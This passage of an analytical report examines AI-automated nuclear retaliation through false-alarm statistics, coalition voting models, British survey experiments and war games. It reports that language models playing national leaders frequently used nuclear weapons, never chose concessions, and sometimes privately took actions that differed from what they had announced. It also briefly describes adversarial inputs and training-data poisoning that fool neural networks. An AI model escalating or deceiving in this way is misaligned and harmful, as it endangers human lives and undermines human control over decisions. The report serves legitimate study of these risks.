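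The program could not launch anything, and there is no good evidence that it brought Soviet leaders close to doing so. But the officers looked for signs of an attack, and hardly anyone collected signs that the West had no such plan. Better computers would not have fixed this fault. A rising number of warnings could mean that war was getting closer, or just that more people were looking. If an AI had been trained on the same reports, its output would have reflected the KGB's fears while looking more objective than the officers' opinions.

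### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack is 0.1% a year, and the warning system detects 95% of real attacks and produces one serious false alarm a year. These figures are only illustrations, though the senators' count implies a higher false alarm rate of two or three a year for 1979 and 1980.

In an average year, the system will produce 0.00095 real alarms and one false one. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

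0.00095 / (0.00095 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

If a machine launched at every serious alarm, about 999 of every 1,000 launches would be mistakes. Attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones, even though the system misses only one attack in 20. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it also arises when doctors test healthy people for a rare disease.

Better detection hardly helps. If the system caught every attack, the share of real alarms would still be about 0.1%. What matters is getting rid of the false ones. If a person checks each alarm, rejects 99% of the false ones and keeps all the real ones, the calculation becomes:

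0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

Human checking raises the odds that an alarm is real about 90-fold, but more than nine in ten alarms that pass the check are still false. The check would have to reject about 99.9% of false alarms before an alarm that passed was as likely to be real as false.

An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If there were a 10% chance of attack during one very tense month, and false alarms continued at their usual rate of one a year, about 53% of alarms that month would be real. A reading that an officer should almost certainly dismiss in a quiet year could then deserve serious attention. But false alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because forces move around, exercises look more threatening and one side's system may react to the other's. An automated system would need an estimate of how likely war was to interpret its sensor readings, and making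 that estimate is a political judgement as much as a technical one.

Small yearly risks also add up. In the example with a human check, 1% of false alarms get through, so a system that launched at every alarm that passed the check would have about a 1% chance of launching by accident each year. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of at least one accidental launch in 30 years is:

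1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

A system with a 0.1% risk of retaliating by mistake each year would have about a 3% risk of doing so at least once in 30 years. Keeping the 30-year risk below 1% would require a yearly risk of no more than about one in 3,000.

It would be very hard to show that a machine was this reliable. Engineers cannot test it for thousands of years, and a long record without accidents is weaker evidence than it seems. With a 1% yearly risk, a country would have about an even chance of going 69 years without an accidental launch. The absence of accidental nuclear war so far is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable.

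### What AI would improve

AI could reduce false alarms. Software can compare the output of many satellites and radars faster than officers can, and may notice at once when two of them disagree. In 1979 this comparison took about six minutes. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and they think it could also give leaders more time to decide in a crisis.

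Much of this improvement does not need AI. After the false alarms, NORAD used ordinary engineering to fix the known faults. It built a separate site for testing software, to keep test data out of the live system, and added error checks to its warning messages. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), concluded that the new checks should prevent a repeat of the June 1980 alerts. AI would be most useful against false alarms that nobody had anticipated, but it would also be hardest to test on those.

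### What AI could make worse

Engineers have no real nuclear attacks to train a machine on, so they would have to use missile tests, exercises and simulations. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. In a crisis, submarines leave port, aircraft disperse, satellites may fail and governments send each other unusual signals, so the system would have to decide whether to retaliate in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

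More simulated attacks would help only if the simulations were accurate. A simulation contains its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack, so the AI could score very well on it and still fail when the enemy did something else. KGB officers had a similar problem with their list of warning signs.

An enemy would also have new ways to feed the machine the false data O'Brien feared. Horowitz and colleagues describe how someone can make small changes to the data a neural network receives so that it detects with high confidence something that isn't there, or can tamper with its training examples so that it learns the wrong thing. In 2019, they knew of no complete defence against the first method. An enemy planning a real attack could also use false data to make its missiles look like birds or weather, so that the machine doesn't fire.

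Mistakes by a learning system are also harder to repair. In 1980, engineers traced three false warnings to a single component and could replace it. A neural network stores what it has learned across a very large number of numerical settings, so there may be no faulty part to find. Retraining may remove one error and introduce another, and engineers would have few real cases on which to test the retrained system.

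Keeping a person in charge of the launch reduces these dangers, but only if that person really checks the machine's work. Automation bias makes this less likely. Keating gives an example reported by CNN. During the war with Iran in 2026, a US military analyst used AI to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board it, and military aircraft were in the air when an official found the mistake. One of CNN's unnamed sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

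Thorne adds in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* that the analyst also used AI to turn the chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report. That step may have done as much harm as the original mistake, because readers would have seen a familiar official document instead of a chatbot's guess. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford University, told Keating that there were bad intelligence officers before AI, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident about an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

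A person caught the error, so the case also supports human checking. But that person had more than the few minutes available after a missile warning, and the operation, unlike a nuclear launch, could still be called off.

In the base-rate example, the human check rejected 99% of false alarms. If automation bias reduced this to 90%, fewer than 1% of the alarms that passed the check would be real. The yearly chance of an accidental launch would rise from 1% to 10%, and the chance of at least one over 30 years would be about 96%.

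Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that current AI could help start a nuclear war by worsening blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and giving leaders more information than they can handle. For example, a president who has six minutes to decide and 40 AI-generated assessments to read may simply follow the recommendation at the top.

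That recommendation may also reflect the president's own views. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI can repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". For example, a leader who already expects an attack might ask the AI only for evidence that one is coming.

The options shown on the screen can also affect whether people retaliate. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, describe research in which people faced a nuclear decision. Many chose "no launch" when it was listed as an option. When it was missing, most chose some form of retaliation, even if they felt uneasy about it. These were ordinary citizens, and a president might behave differently. The problem is easy to fix. Any software that proposes replies to an attack should show "do not launch" and "wait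 and verify" as prominently as the strikes.

### When several states share the decision

Another way to reduce mistakes is to require more than one government to agree to retaliate. No group of states currently owns nuclear weapons jointly and decides together whether to use them. The American weapons in Europe, for example, remain under American control. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026), of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, considers how a coalition that did share its weapons should vote.

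In his model, the members agree on a voting rule and make it public. Each then receives a signal about whether an attack has happened and votes, without bargaining, on whether to retaliate. The coalition retaliates if enough members vote for it. Governments could cast the votes themselves or leave them to software. The same mathematics would apply to one country that ran several warning programs and required some number of them to agree before it retaliated.

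Let p be the chance that a member votes to retaliate after a real attack, and q the chance that it does so when there has been no attack. If there are n members with one vote each, and t votes are needed, the chance of retaliation after a real attack is:

R = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n members. The chance F of retaliating by mistake has the same formula with q in place of p. An attacker weighs R against what it could gain or lose, as it does when facing a single state.

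The table is for four members who judge independently. Each votes to retaliate with probability 0.9 in a real attack and 0.1 in a false alarm. The last column is based on an assumed rate of one serious false alarm a year.

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm | At least one mistaken retaliation in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.99% | 34.4% | almost certain |
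| 2 of 4 | 99.6% | 5.2% | 80% |
| 3 of 4 | 94.8% | 0.37% | 10.5% |
| 4 of 4 | 65.6% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

A single member deciding alone would retaliate in 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. Requiring three votes out of four raises the first figure and lowers the second. Voting is attractive mainly because most other measures that prevent mistakes also make retaliation less certain.

Requiring unanimity makes retaliation much less likely after a real attack than the other rules do, but it is by far the safest rule in peacetime. Its 65.6% chance of retaliation may also be enough for deterrence, since any chance above 1% was enough in the earlier example of an attacker that would gain 10 or lose 990. Rules that make retaliation more certain are needed only against an attacker that thinks waiting is almost as dangerous as attacking.

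Aambø compared seven ways of distributing voting power among four members, using 14 sets of assumptions about how often each member would be right. He scored how well each arrangement separated real attacks from false alarms, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Equal votes scored 0.932 on average. Giving one member all the power scored 0.719, and did worse than guessing when that member was the least accurate. Giving slightly more weight to members with better technology scored 0.931, and worked best if those members really were more accurate.

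He also found that when members had equal voting power, the best number of votes to require was usually two out of four. He calls this majority rule, although he defines a majority as more than half. Excluding one set in which the members were nearly guessing, this rule led to retaliation after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms on average.

That is an alarming error rate for nuclear weapons. With one serious false alarm a year, it would make a mistaken retaliation about 98% likely within 30 years. The recommendation depends on Aambø's decision to score the rules by subtracting F from R. This treats a missed retaliation and a mistaken one as equally bad, and ignores how much more common false alarms are than attacks. In the table above, the two-vote and three-vote rules both score 0.944, though the two-vote rule makes 14 times as many mistakes. A coalition that cared about accidents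 would require at least three votes.

The coalition would then have to decide what to do about members that cannot vote. If an attack destroyed one capital before the vote, a rule requiring unanimity would make retaliation impossible. If three votes were needed, the other three members would all have to agree, which happens 73% of the time in the example. An attacker could therefore weaken the strictest rules by cutting off a single member. Counting silence as a vote to retaliate would solve this, but a member cut off by a broken cable would then also count as voting for nuclear war.

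The numbers in the table also depend on the members making mistakes independently. Aambø accepts that this is very unlikely, because allies share intelligence and influence one another. If all four relied on the same satellites and reacted the same way, their four votes would be no more reliable than one, and every rule would give 90% and 10%.

Even a small chance of a shared fault makes mistaken retaliation much more likely. Suppose that a fault in a shared network misleads all four members at once in 5% of false alarms. In the other 95%, they make mistakes independently, at a rate that leaves each member wrong in 10% of false alarms overall. A rule requiring a unanimous vote then fails in about 5% of false alarms, roughly 500 times the 0.01% rate with fully independent mistakes. Requiring only three votes gives almost the same result, so changing the voting rule no longer makes the coalition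 much safer.

The 1979 training tape is an example of a shared fault, since NORAD's computer sent the same false attack warning to command centres in three allied countries. If those countries had been voting, each would have seen the other two receive the same warning and might have taken this as confirmation. The members would need separate satellites and radars, and warning software built by different teams from different data, to get the benefit of four votes. Most allies share these systems because they cannot afford their own.

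## What have experiments found about automated threats and AI-made decisions?

Researchers cannot test automated retaliation on real governments, so they study it indirectly. Some have asked citizens and politicians how their country should respond to a hypothetical automated nuclear threat. Others have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in a simulated crisis.

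### A Russian threat over Estonia

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, it is 2030 and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. The war in Ukraine ended five years earlier, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia still has a large nuclear arsenal.

The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 British respondents. An earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's paper describes the ambiguous threat that all of them read first. In the scenario, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia, but nobody mentioned using nuclear weapons. Respondents also read that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack.

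Each person then read a second version, in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. About half the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. The rest read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning sensors detected the missiles or aircraft, and that a computer would have the final say. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order. The group with the automated threat also read that the agencies had confirmed the system was switched on.

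Explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons had a large effect, whether a human or a machine would make the decision. The share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%. Support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%.

Automation made the explicit threat even more believable. On average, people who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to want to back down, with 20% strongly opposing crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's treaty commitment and some respondents' belief that Russia was bluffing.

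The automated system also made people more afraid of an accident. Their estimate of the chance that Russia would fire by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line, was over 13 points higher than the other group's.

This complicates the result about backing down. Taken at face value, the answers mean that automation raised the risk by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it didn't. Holding back therefore reduced the risk no more with the machine than with Putin, yet people were more willing to hold back when the machine was involved. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way. They may also have wanted to avoid anything involving such a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could persuade a country to back down, but this makes sense only if backing down reduces the risk.

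The researchers repeated the survey in February 2024 with about 1,060 people and milder wording. The first version had included a statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that statement and the matching one about Putin because a real system might well have an override. People still found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat more willing to back down, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

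(In their War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz give the increase in belief as over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens. The sample size fits the second survey, though the figure also matches the increase in fear of accidents in the first.)

They had also expected automation to work against Russia by making the British public more hostile and more willing to pay for defence. Compared with the ambiguous threat, explicit nuclear threats made Russia seem more threatening, increased support for significantly higher military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. But automating the threat had no further measurable effect on any of these. One likely reason is that people who have just read an explicit nuclear threat are already so alarmed that their answers have little room to move.

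A government that has already decided to make an explicit threat might conclude from this that automating it would do little political harm. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders often avoid explicit threats, so the realistic alternative to an automated threat may be an ambiguous one. Automated threats did provoke a reaction when compared with ambiguous threats.

### Asking members of Parliament

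Public opinion can influence the people who decide whether to cross a nuclear red line. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises an experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support for a nuclear strike made them more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country that had none. It also made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible to them.

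Politicians tend to respond to survey experiments much as the public does. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 experiments run on both groups. The effects went in the same direction in over 98% of cases and were of similar size in almost 90%. But other studies have found large differences between the two groups on nuclear questions, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran their third experiment on 117 members of Parliament in October 2024.

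Because so few MPs took part, each one read all three threats, in the milder wording. They read the ambiguous threat first, then the two explicit ones in random order.

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No clear difference | 9 points higher |
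| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the human-controlled one and 39.1% after the automated one. The last two figures are practically the same, and the MPs also thought an accident about equally likely under either explicit threat (26% and 28%). Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may trust a government to test such a system before using it. If so, the MPs would disagree with many specialists. In an earlier survey of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority thought emerging technologies such as AI increased the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

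Yet the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. In a group of 117, that is a net change of ten or eleven people. On the original seven-point scale, the average moved by only 0.18 of a point. If automation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about two times in 100 according to the published version, or about one in 100 according to the earlier version.

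That is reasonable evidence of an effect, but it is weaker than it looks from the single figure. Researchers who test three outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have about a 14% chance of getting at least one if the outcomes are independent. But Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted this result, and the first public survey had found the same thing. Automation probably makes a small number of people readier to back down.

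The automated threat made MPs more willing to back down, even though they didn't find it more believable. This is odd, because a decision-maker who weighs only average gains against average losses should respond the same way to two threats that each have a 39% chance of being carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the unfamiliar machine, which can't be bargained with, and so given more weight to the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that with an unprecedented automated threat, they would have a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The survey had room for only three outcome questions, and its results fit both explanations.

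The difference matters for how long the effect would last. Uncertainty about a new kind of machine should fade as governments learn more about it. A good excuse might also stop working after it is first used.

### From conquest to retaliation

The experiments did not test the hardest part of making an automated threat, which is convincing anyone that the system exists. Respondents were told that two intelligence services had confirmed that the system existed and was switched on. A real government would probably have to guess. If respondents had thought there was a 50% chance that the system was real, and had weighted their answers accordingly, the 12-point gain in the first survey would have shrunk to about six points.

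The surveys also tested a threat made for conquest, with Russia's leaders alive and in control. People doubt that a leader in that position would be willing to carry out the threat, whereas after a decapitation strike they mostly doubt that anyone would be able to. A survey about Estonia is therefore little evidence about retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the deterrence of a decapitating attack to later research.

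It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from AI. The scenario mentions "artificial intelligence systems" but describes a simple rule to launch if the sensors detect missiles or aircraft. Respondents might have reacted the same way to a 1980s computer connected to a radar. Nobody knows whether they would fear a learning system more, because it is harder to predict, or less, because they would expect it to make fewer mistakes.

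The survey participants also had nothing at stake. A prime minister facing this threat would have secret intelligence, allies to consult and several days of debate to draw on, any of which could matter more than whether a person or a machine controlled the missiles. There is also some historical reason to doubt that nuclear threats work for conquest. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Schwartz and Horowitz compare their scenario to this case, which sceptics cite as a failure of nuclear blackmail. Pakistan's leaders kept the launch decision in human hands, so the case doesn't rule out that automation would make such threats more effective, but a modest change in survey answers is weak evidence that it would.

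War games are more realistic because players have to act and then deal with the other side's response. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series of games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from several countries. Some teams learned of a weakness that would let them hack the enemy's nuclear command system. Many of them used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. A state that builds a retaliatory machine adds another such target. Its rivals may be tempted to disable the machine in a crisis, when its owner is most likely to interpret any interference as the start of an attack.

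### Language models as national leaders

The surveys tested how people respond to a machine that follows a fixed rule. Other researchers have asked what an AI would do if it made the decisions itself.

The first experiments of this kind used models that are now long outdated. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that small changes in how the researchers described the crisis strongly affected the models.

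Payne, of King's College London, thought these studies were too simple to show how reputation and trust develop over a long crisis, so he built a longer game and had three newer models play it: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. The seven scenarios included a dispute watched by nervous allies, a race for rare minerals and a plot to overthrow the government.

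In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options, adapted from an escalation ladder Herman Kahn devised in the 1960s, ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne also built in accidents. Any nuclear move, even a threat, had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something more drastic, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was accidental.

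At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, usually in a limited strike on a military target. The table shows how far each model escalated in its 14 appearances, with a game against itself counting as two.

| Model | Used a nuclear weapon | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
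| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini selected it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 selected a lesser step and the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions.

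### The rules of the game

The scoring partly explains these alarming figures. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two moves, and a side that got far enough ahead won immediately. A model that responded to a nuclear strike with restraint would therefore usually lose territory.

The instructions also discouraged concessions. In the scenario with nervous allies, the models read that backing down would lead other countries to defect. In the scenario about a coup, they read that defeat would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". Payne suggests that the lack of concessions may come from how companies train the models, or from the models treating any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the models were following instructions that described concessions as disastrous.

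The game also mostly left out retaliation, which matters more for this report. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. A real attacker would have to fear a second strike, but a player that launched alone could gain enough territory to win, which ended the game before the victim could reply. Two games ended this way on their last possible turn.

The rules don't fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario with nervous allies, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, they were threatening each other's cities before the game ended on turn 16. A model's training matters too, but nobody outside the companies can be sure which part of it caused the difference.

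Payne had no human players either. He calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But real leaders have never been scored this way, and people playing the same game might also have used nuclear weapons freely. The 2024 comparison with experts suggests that the models would still have been more aggressive than people, but it involved a different crisis and older models.

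### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won. Only one game was decided by territory, and half of the 12 ended well before the deadline.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than any other model. Without a deadline, it lost every game against another model and used nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline.

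The change could be abrupt. In one game of the coup scenario, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, sometimes announcing stronger action than it took. On turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out war.

Payne suspects that training had given GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. That is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the deadlines because he didn't run the same scenario with and without one. The scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, and in one of them the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

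That scenario is the closest the tournament came to a false warning of attack. The models read that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours, and that hesitation meant annihilation. In one game, Gemini selected all-out nuclear war by turn 4. In another, Claude wrote on the same turn that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it selected a less aggressive move. Because the models responded so differently to the same text, a government could not assume that an AI would be cautious or reckless just because another AI had been.

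### Two sides that believed each other

Payne claims that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict instead of preventing it, which may surprise anyone who hopes that credible threats keep the peace. In his game, a player had high credibility if its opponent judged that it did what it announced and followed through on its aims.

The evidence is three games, in which each model played itself, and only the Claude game fits the claim well. The two copies of Claude, both highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, but nobody used a nuclear weapon in their 40-turn game. The two copies of Gemini had little credibility and reached the nuclear level on the first turn.

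Of the two credible pairs, one escalated quickly and the other stayed restrained. The pair that didn't trust each other moved fastest. The three games used different scenarios, and their results don't support a general rule that credibility speeds up war.

The games do support Payne's narrower point that the effect of a player's credibility depends on what the player has said it will do. GPT-5.2's opponents treated its announcements as credible, but in open-ended games it announced restraint, and other models took advantage of this. A reputation for keeping one's word deters an attack only if one has threatened to respond to it. Automated retaliation would make a machine's owner more predictable, which would deter attacks that the machine was certain to answer but would also show an enemy exactly which attacks it would ignore.

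### What a simulated crisis can show about a retaliatory machine

Unlike the models in these games, a system built for retaliation would have to judge from sensor data whether an attack had happened. Payne's models received an accurate written list of the enemy's past moves, so they never had to decide whether a missile was real. They spent most of their effort on bargaining, which a retaliatory machine might not do at all. If the machine followed a fixed rule, such as one that counts nuclear explosions, it would have no strategy for a simulation to reveal.

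The results are more relevant to a government that wants to use a general-purpose language model to advise its leaders in a crisis or to choose among replies. Even a few games can show that a kind of behaviour is possible. For example, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have missed its turnaround and concluded that it was cautious. A system built to launch on warning would always work against a deadline, with its owner facing disaster, so calm tests would be a particularly poor guide to its behaviour.

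Payne argues that the models' written reasoning, about 780,000 words, often does explain their moves, since they wrote it before selecting an action and its quality matched their results. But he also found that GPT-5.2 could describe the danger it was in and then do nothing about it. An inspector who relied on such text to predict a launch could be badly wrong.

A few games can't show how often something will happen. Claude never reached all-out war in its 14 appearances, but if it had a 19% chance of doing so each time, and the appearances were independent, it would still avoid all-out war in all 14 about one time in 20. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on all his findings. He also expected newer versions to replace the three models soon, and those may behave differently. Some tendencies may carry over, though. In an earlier study he co-wrote, which covered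 nearly 32,000 decisions in a much simpler game of cooperation and betrayal, the previous generation of models from the same companies showed similar tendencies, with Google's the most ruthless and OpenAI's the most cooperative.

To be 95% confident that a machine would launch by mistake in fewer than one crisis in 3,000, testers would need to run about 9,000 simulated crises without a mistaken launch. A computer could run that many, but they would need to include realistic sensor data and a representative share of faults like the training tape of 1979. Even then, the results would apply only to crises resembling those the testers had thought of, and to the exact version of the software they had tested.

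## How would rivals respond, and what arms race would follow?

A state that builds a retaliatory machine may consider it harmless to anyone who doesn't attack. Its rivals can't see the code, so they have to plan for what the machine might do. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

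One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed it to protect its shipping, but the same ships could cut off another country's trade or isolate its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy, British leaders saw it as a threat to them. They often overlooked that Germany saw the British navy in much the same way.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

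Attack can have the advantage in cost or in timing. If a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, the arms race is likely to continue. If it can spend less, each side's reaction is smaller than the build-up that provoked it, and the race dies down. Timing matters most in a crisis, because a state that would do much better by striking first has a reason not to wait.

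When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other, and they get some warning of aggression because an aggressor first has to build offensive weapons. The worst case is when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell the weapons apart. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. Its leaders planned for war in the belief that attack had a large advantage, but trenches and machine guns soon showed that they were wrong.

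Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Neither side can protect its cities, so a state defends itself by being able to destroy the attacker afterwards. Jervis therefore classifies weapons that can only retaliate as defensive. He counts weapons that destroy the other side's missiles as offensive, along with shields for cities, because a shield could let a state attack without suffering retaliation.

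### A purpose hidden in code

By this standard, a retaliatory machine looks defensive, because one that fires only after nuclear explosions on home territory can't find or destroy a rival's missiles and is no use for starting a war. But a sensor fault could make it fire by mistake and destroy the rival. The owner gets whatever extra deterrence the machine provides, while the rival takes on this new risk without any benefit. This creates a security dilemma even if both states want peace.

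The rival also can't be sure that the machine is programmed to launch only after explosions. The same computers and missiles could be set to launch on warning, or to carry out a threat like the hypothetical Russian one over Estonia. Jervis expected peaceful states to get warning of aggression because offensive weapons usually take a long time to build and are hard to hide. But a programmer could change a machine's trigger in an afternoon, and satellites wouldn't detect the change.

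Diplomats between the world wars argued over whether anyone could distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, even ordinary ones. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain thought it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons clearly belonged on one side or the other, even if nobody could draw an exact line. A rival could look for clear cases of automated retaliation too, by studying what it can see around the machine. A dead hand connected to a few inaccurate missiles is probably a deterrent, but one connected to hundreds of accurate missiles, in a country that also hunts its rival's submarines, is harder to interpret.

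Even a purely defensive machine could help an aggressor. Jervis cites Winston Churchill's report of a 1936 conversation in which the German foreign minister said that Central European countries would rethink their policies once German fortifications kept the French army out. These defenses could protect Germany in the west while it moved east. Kahn worried that a state might use a doomsday machine the same way.

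### The strikes on Iran's leaders

How rivals respond also depends on how much they fear decapitation themselves, and the 2026 attack on Iran gave them a new reason to fear it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, as NPR's *Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, has been killed* (2026) reported. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) says he died in the first hour of the war, in a strike on a meeting of senior officials in Tehran. President Trump wrote that Khamenei "was unable to avoid our Intelligence and Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems".

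Any government that regards the United States as an enemy could conclude that its leaders might die before they knew a war had begun. But the deaths of Iran's leaders did not prevent retaliation. According to Nation Thailand's *Iran confirms Supreme Leader's death, declares 40 days of mourning* (2026), Iran launched hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel and at least seven other countries. AFP reports that Iran kept fighting and quickly replaced the leaders it lost, with Khamenei's son Mojtaba becoming supreme leader. The two sides did not announce a deal to halt the war until June.

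The strikes are therefore good evidence that decapitation can happen, and fairly good evidence that a country can still retaliate afterwards without an automated system. The second finding may not apply to nuclear forces, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and a missile crew can fire a conventional missile without codes from senior leaders. A nuclear attack would also damage communications far more than the bombing of Tehran did.

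The prospect of retaliation did not deter the attack either. If the attackers expected Iran to retaliate and thought they could withstand it, making that retaliation more certain would have changed little. A government that learns from this case might reasonably prioritize a more destructive arsenal over an automated one.

### Five possible responses

A rival has little military reason to build its own dead hand, though most people would expect an arms race to take that form. One side's dead hand doesn't reduce the other's ability to retaliate, so the other doesn't need one to restore the balance. Albert Wohlstetter made a similar point about bombers and missiles in RAND's 1958 paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He complained that Americans confused deterrence with matching the Soviet ability to strike first, instead of asking whether their own forces would survive an attack.

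A rival would copy automated retaliation only if it also feared a decapitation strike or saw automation as a test of nerve. Jervis thought the second was a real danger. When security depends on each side believing that the other will run terrible risks, a government may buy a weapon just to avoid looking weak.

A rival might instead add weapons. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, and its rival expects to destroy 90 of them in a surprise attack and prevent the launch of the other ten by killing the state's leaders. A dead hand would launch those ten. The rival can ignore this if it only wants to deter an attack, because its own missiles deter as well as before. But if it wants to limit the damage in a war, it needs more warheads to destroy the last ten missiles, or interceptors to shoot them down, and the first state then has a reason to build more missiles.

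Whether this arms race continues depends on cost. If it takes two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo, an attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each has to build two missiles for every one the defender adds, and will probably give up first. If each missile carries six warheads that can hit separate targets, one missile can destroy three, and the attacker spends less than the defender to keep up. Public anger is less likely to drive the race, judging by the British surveys, in which automating an explicit threat did not measurably raise support for military spending.

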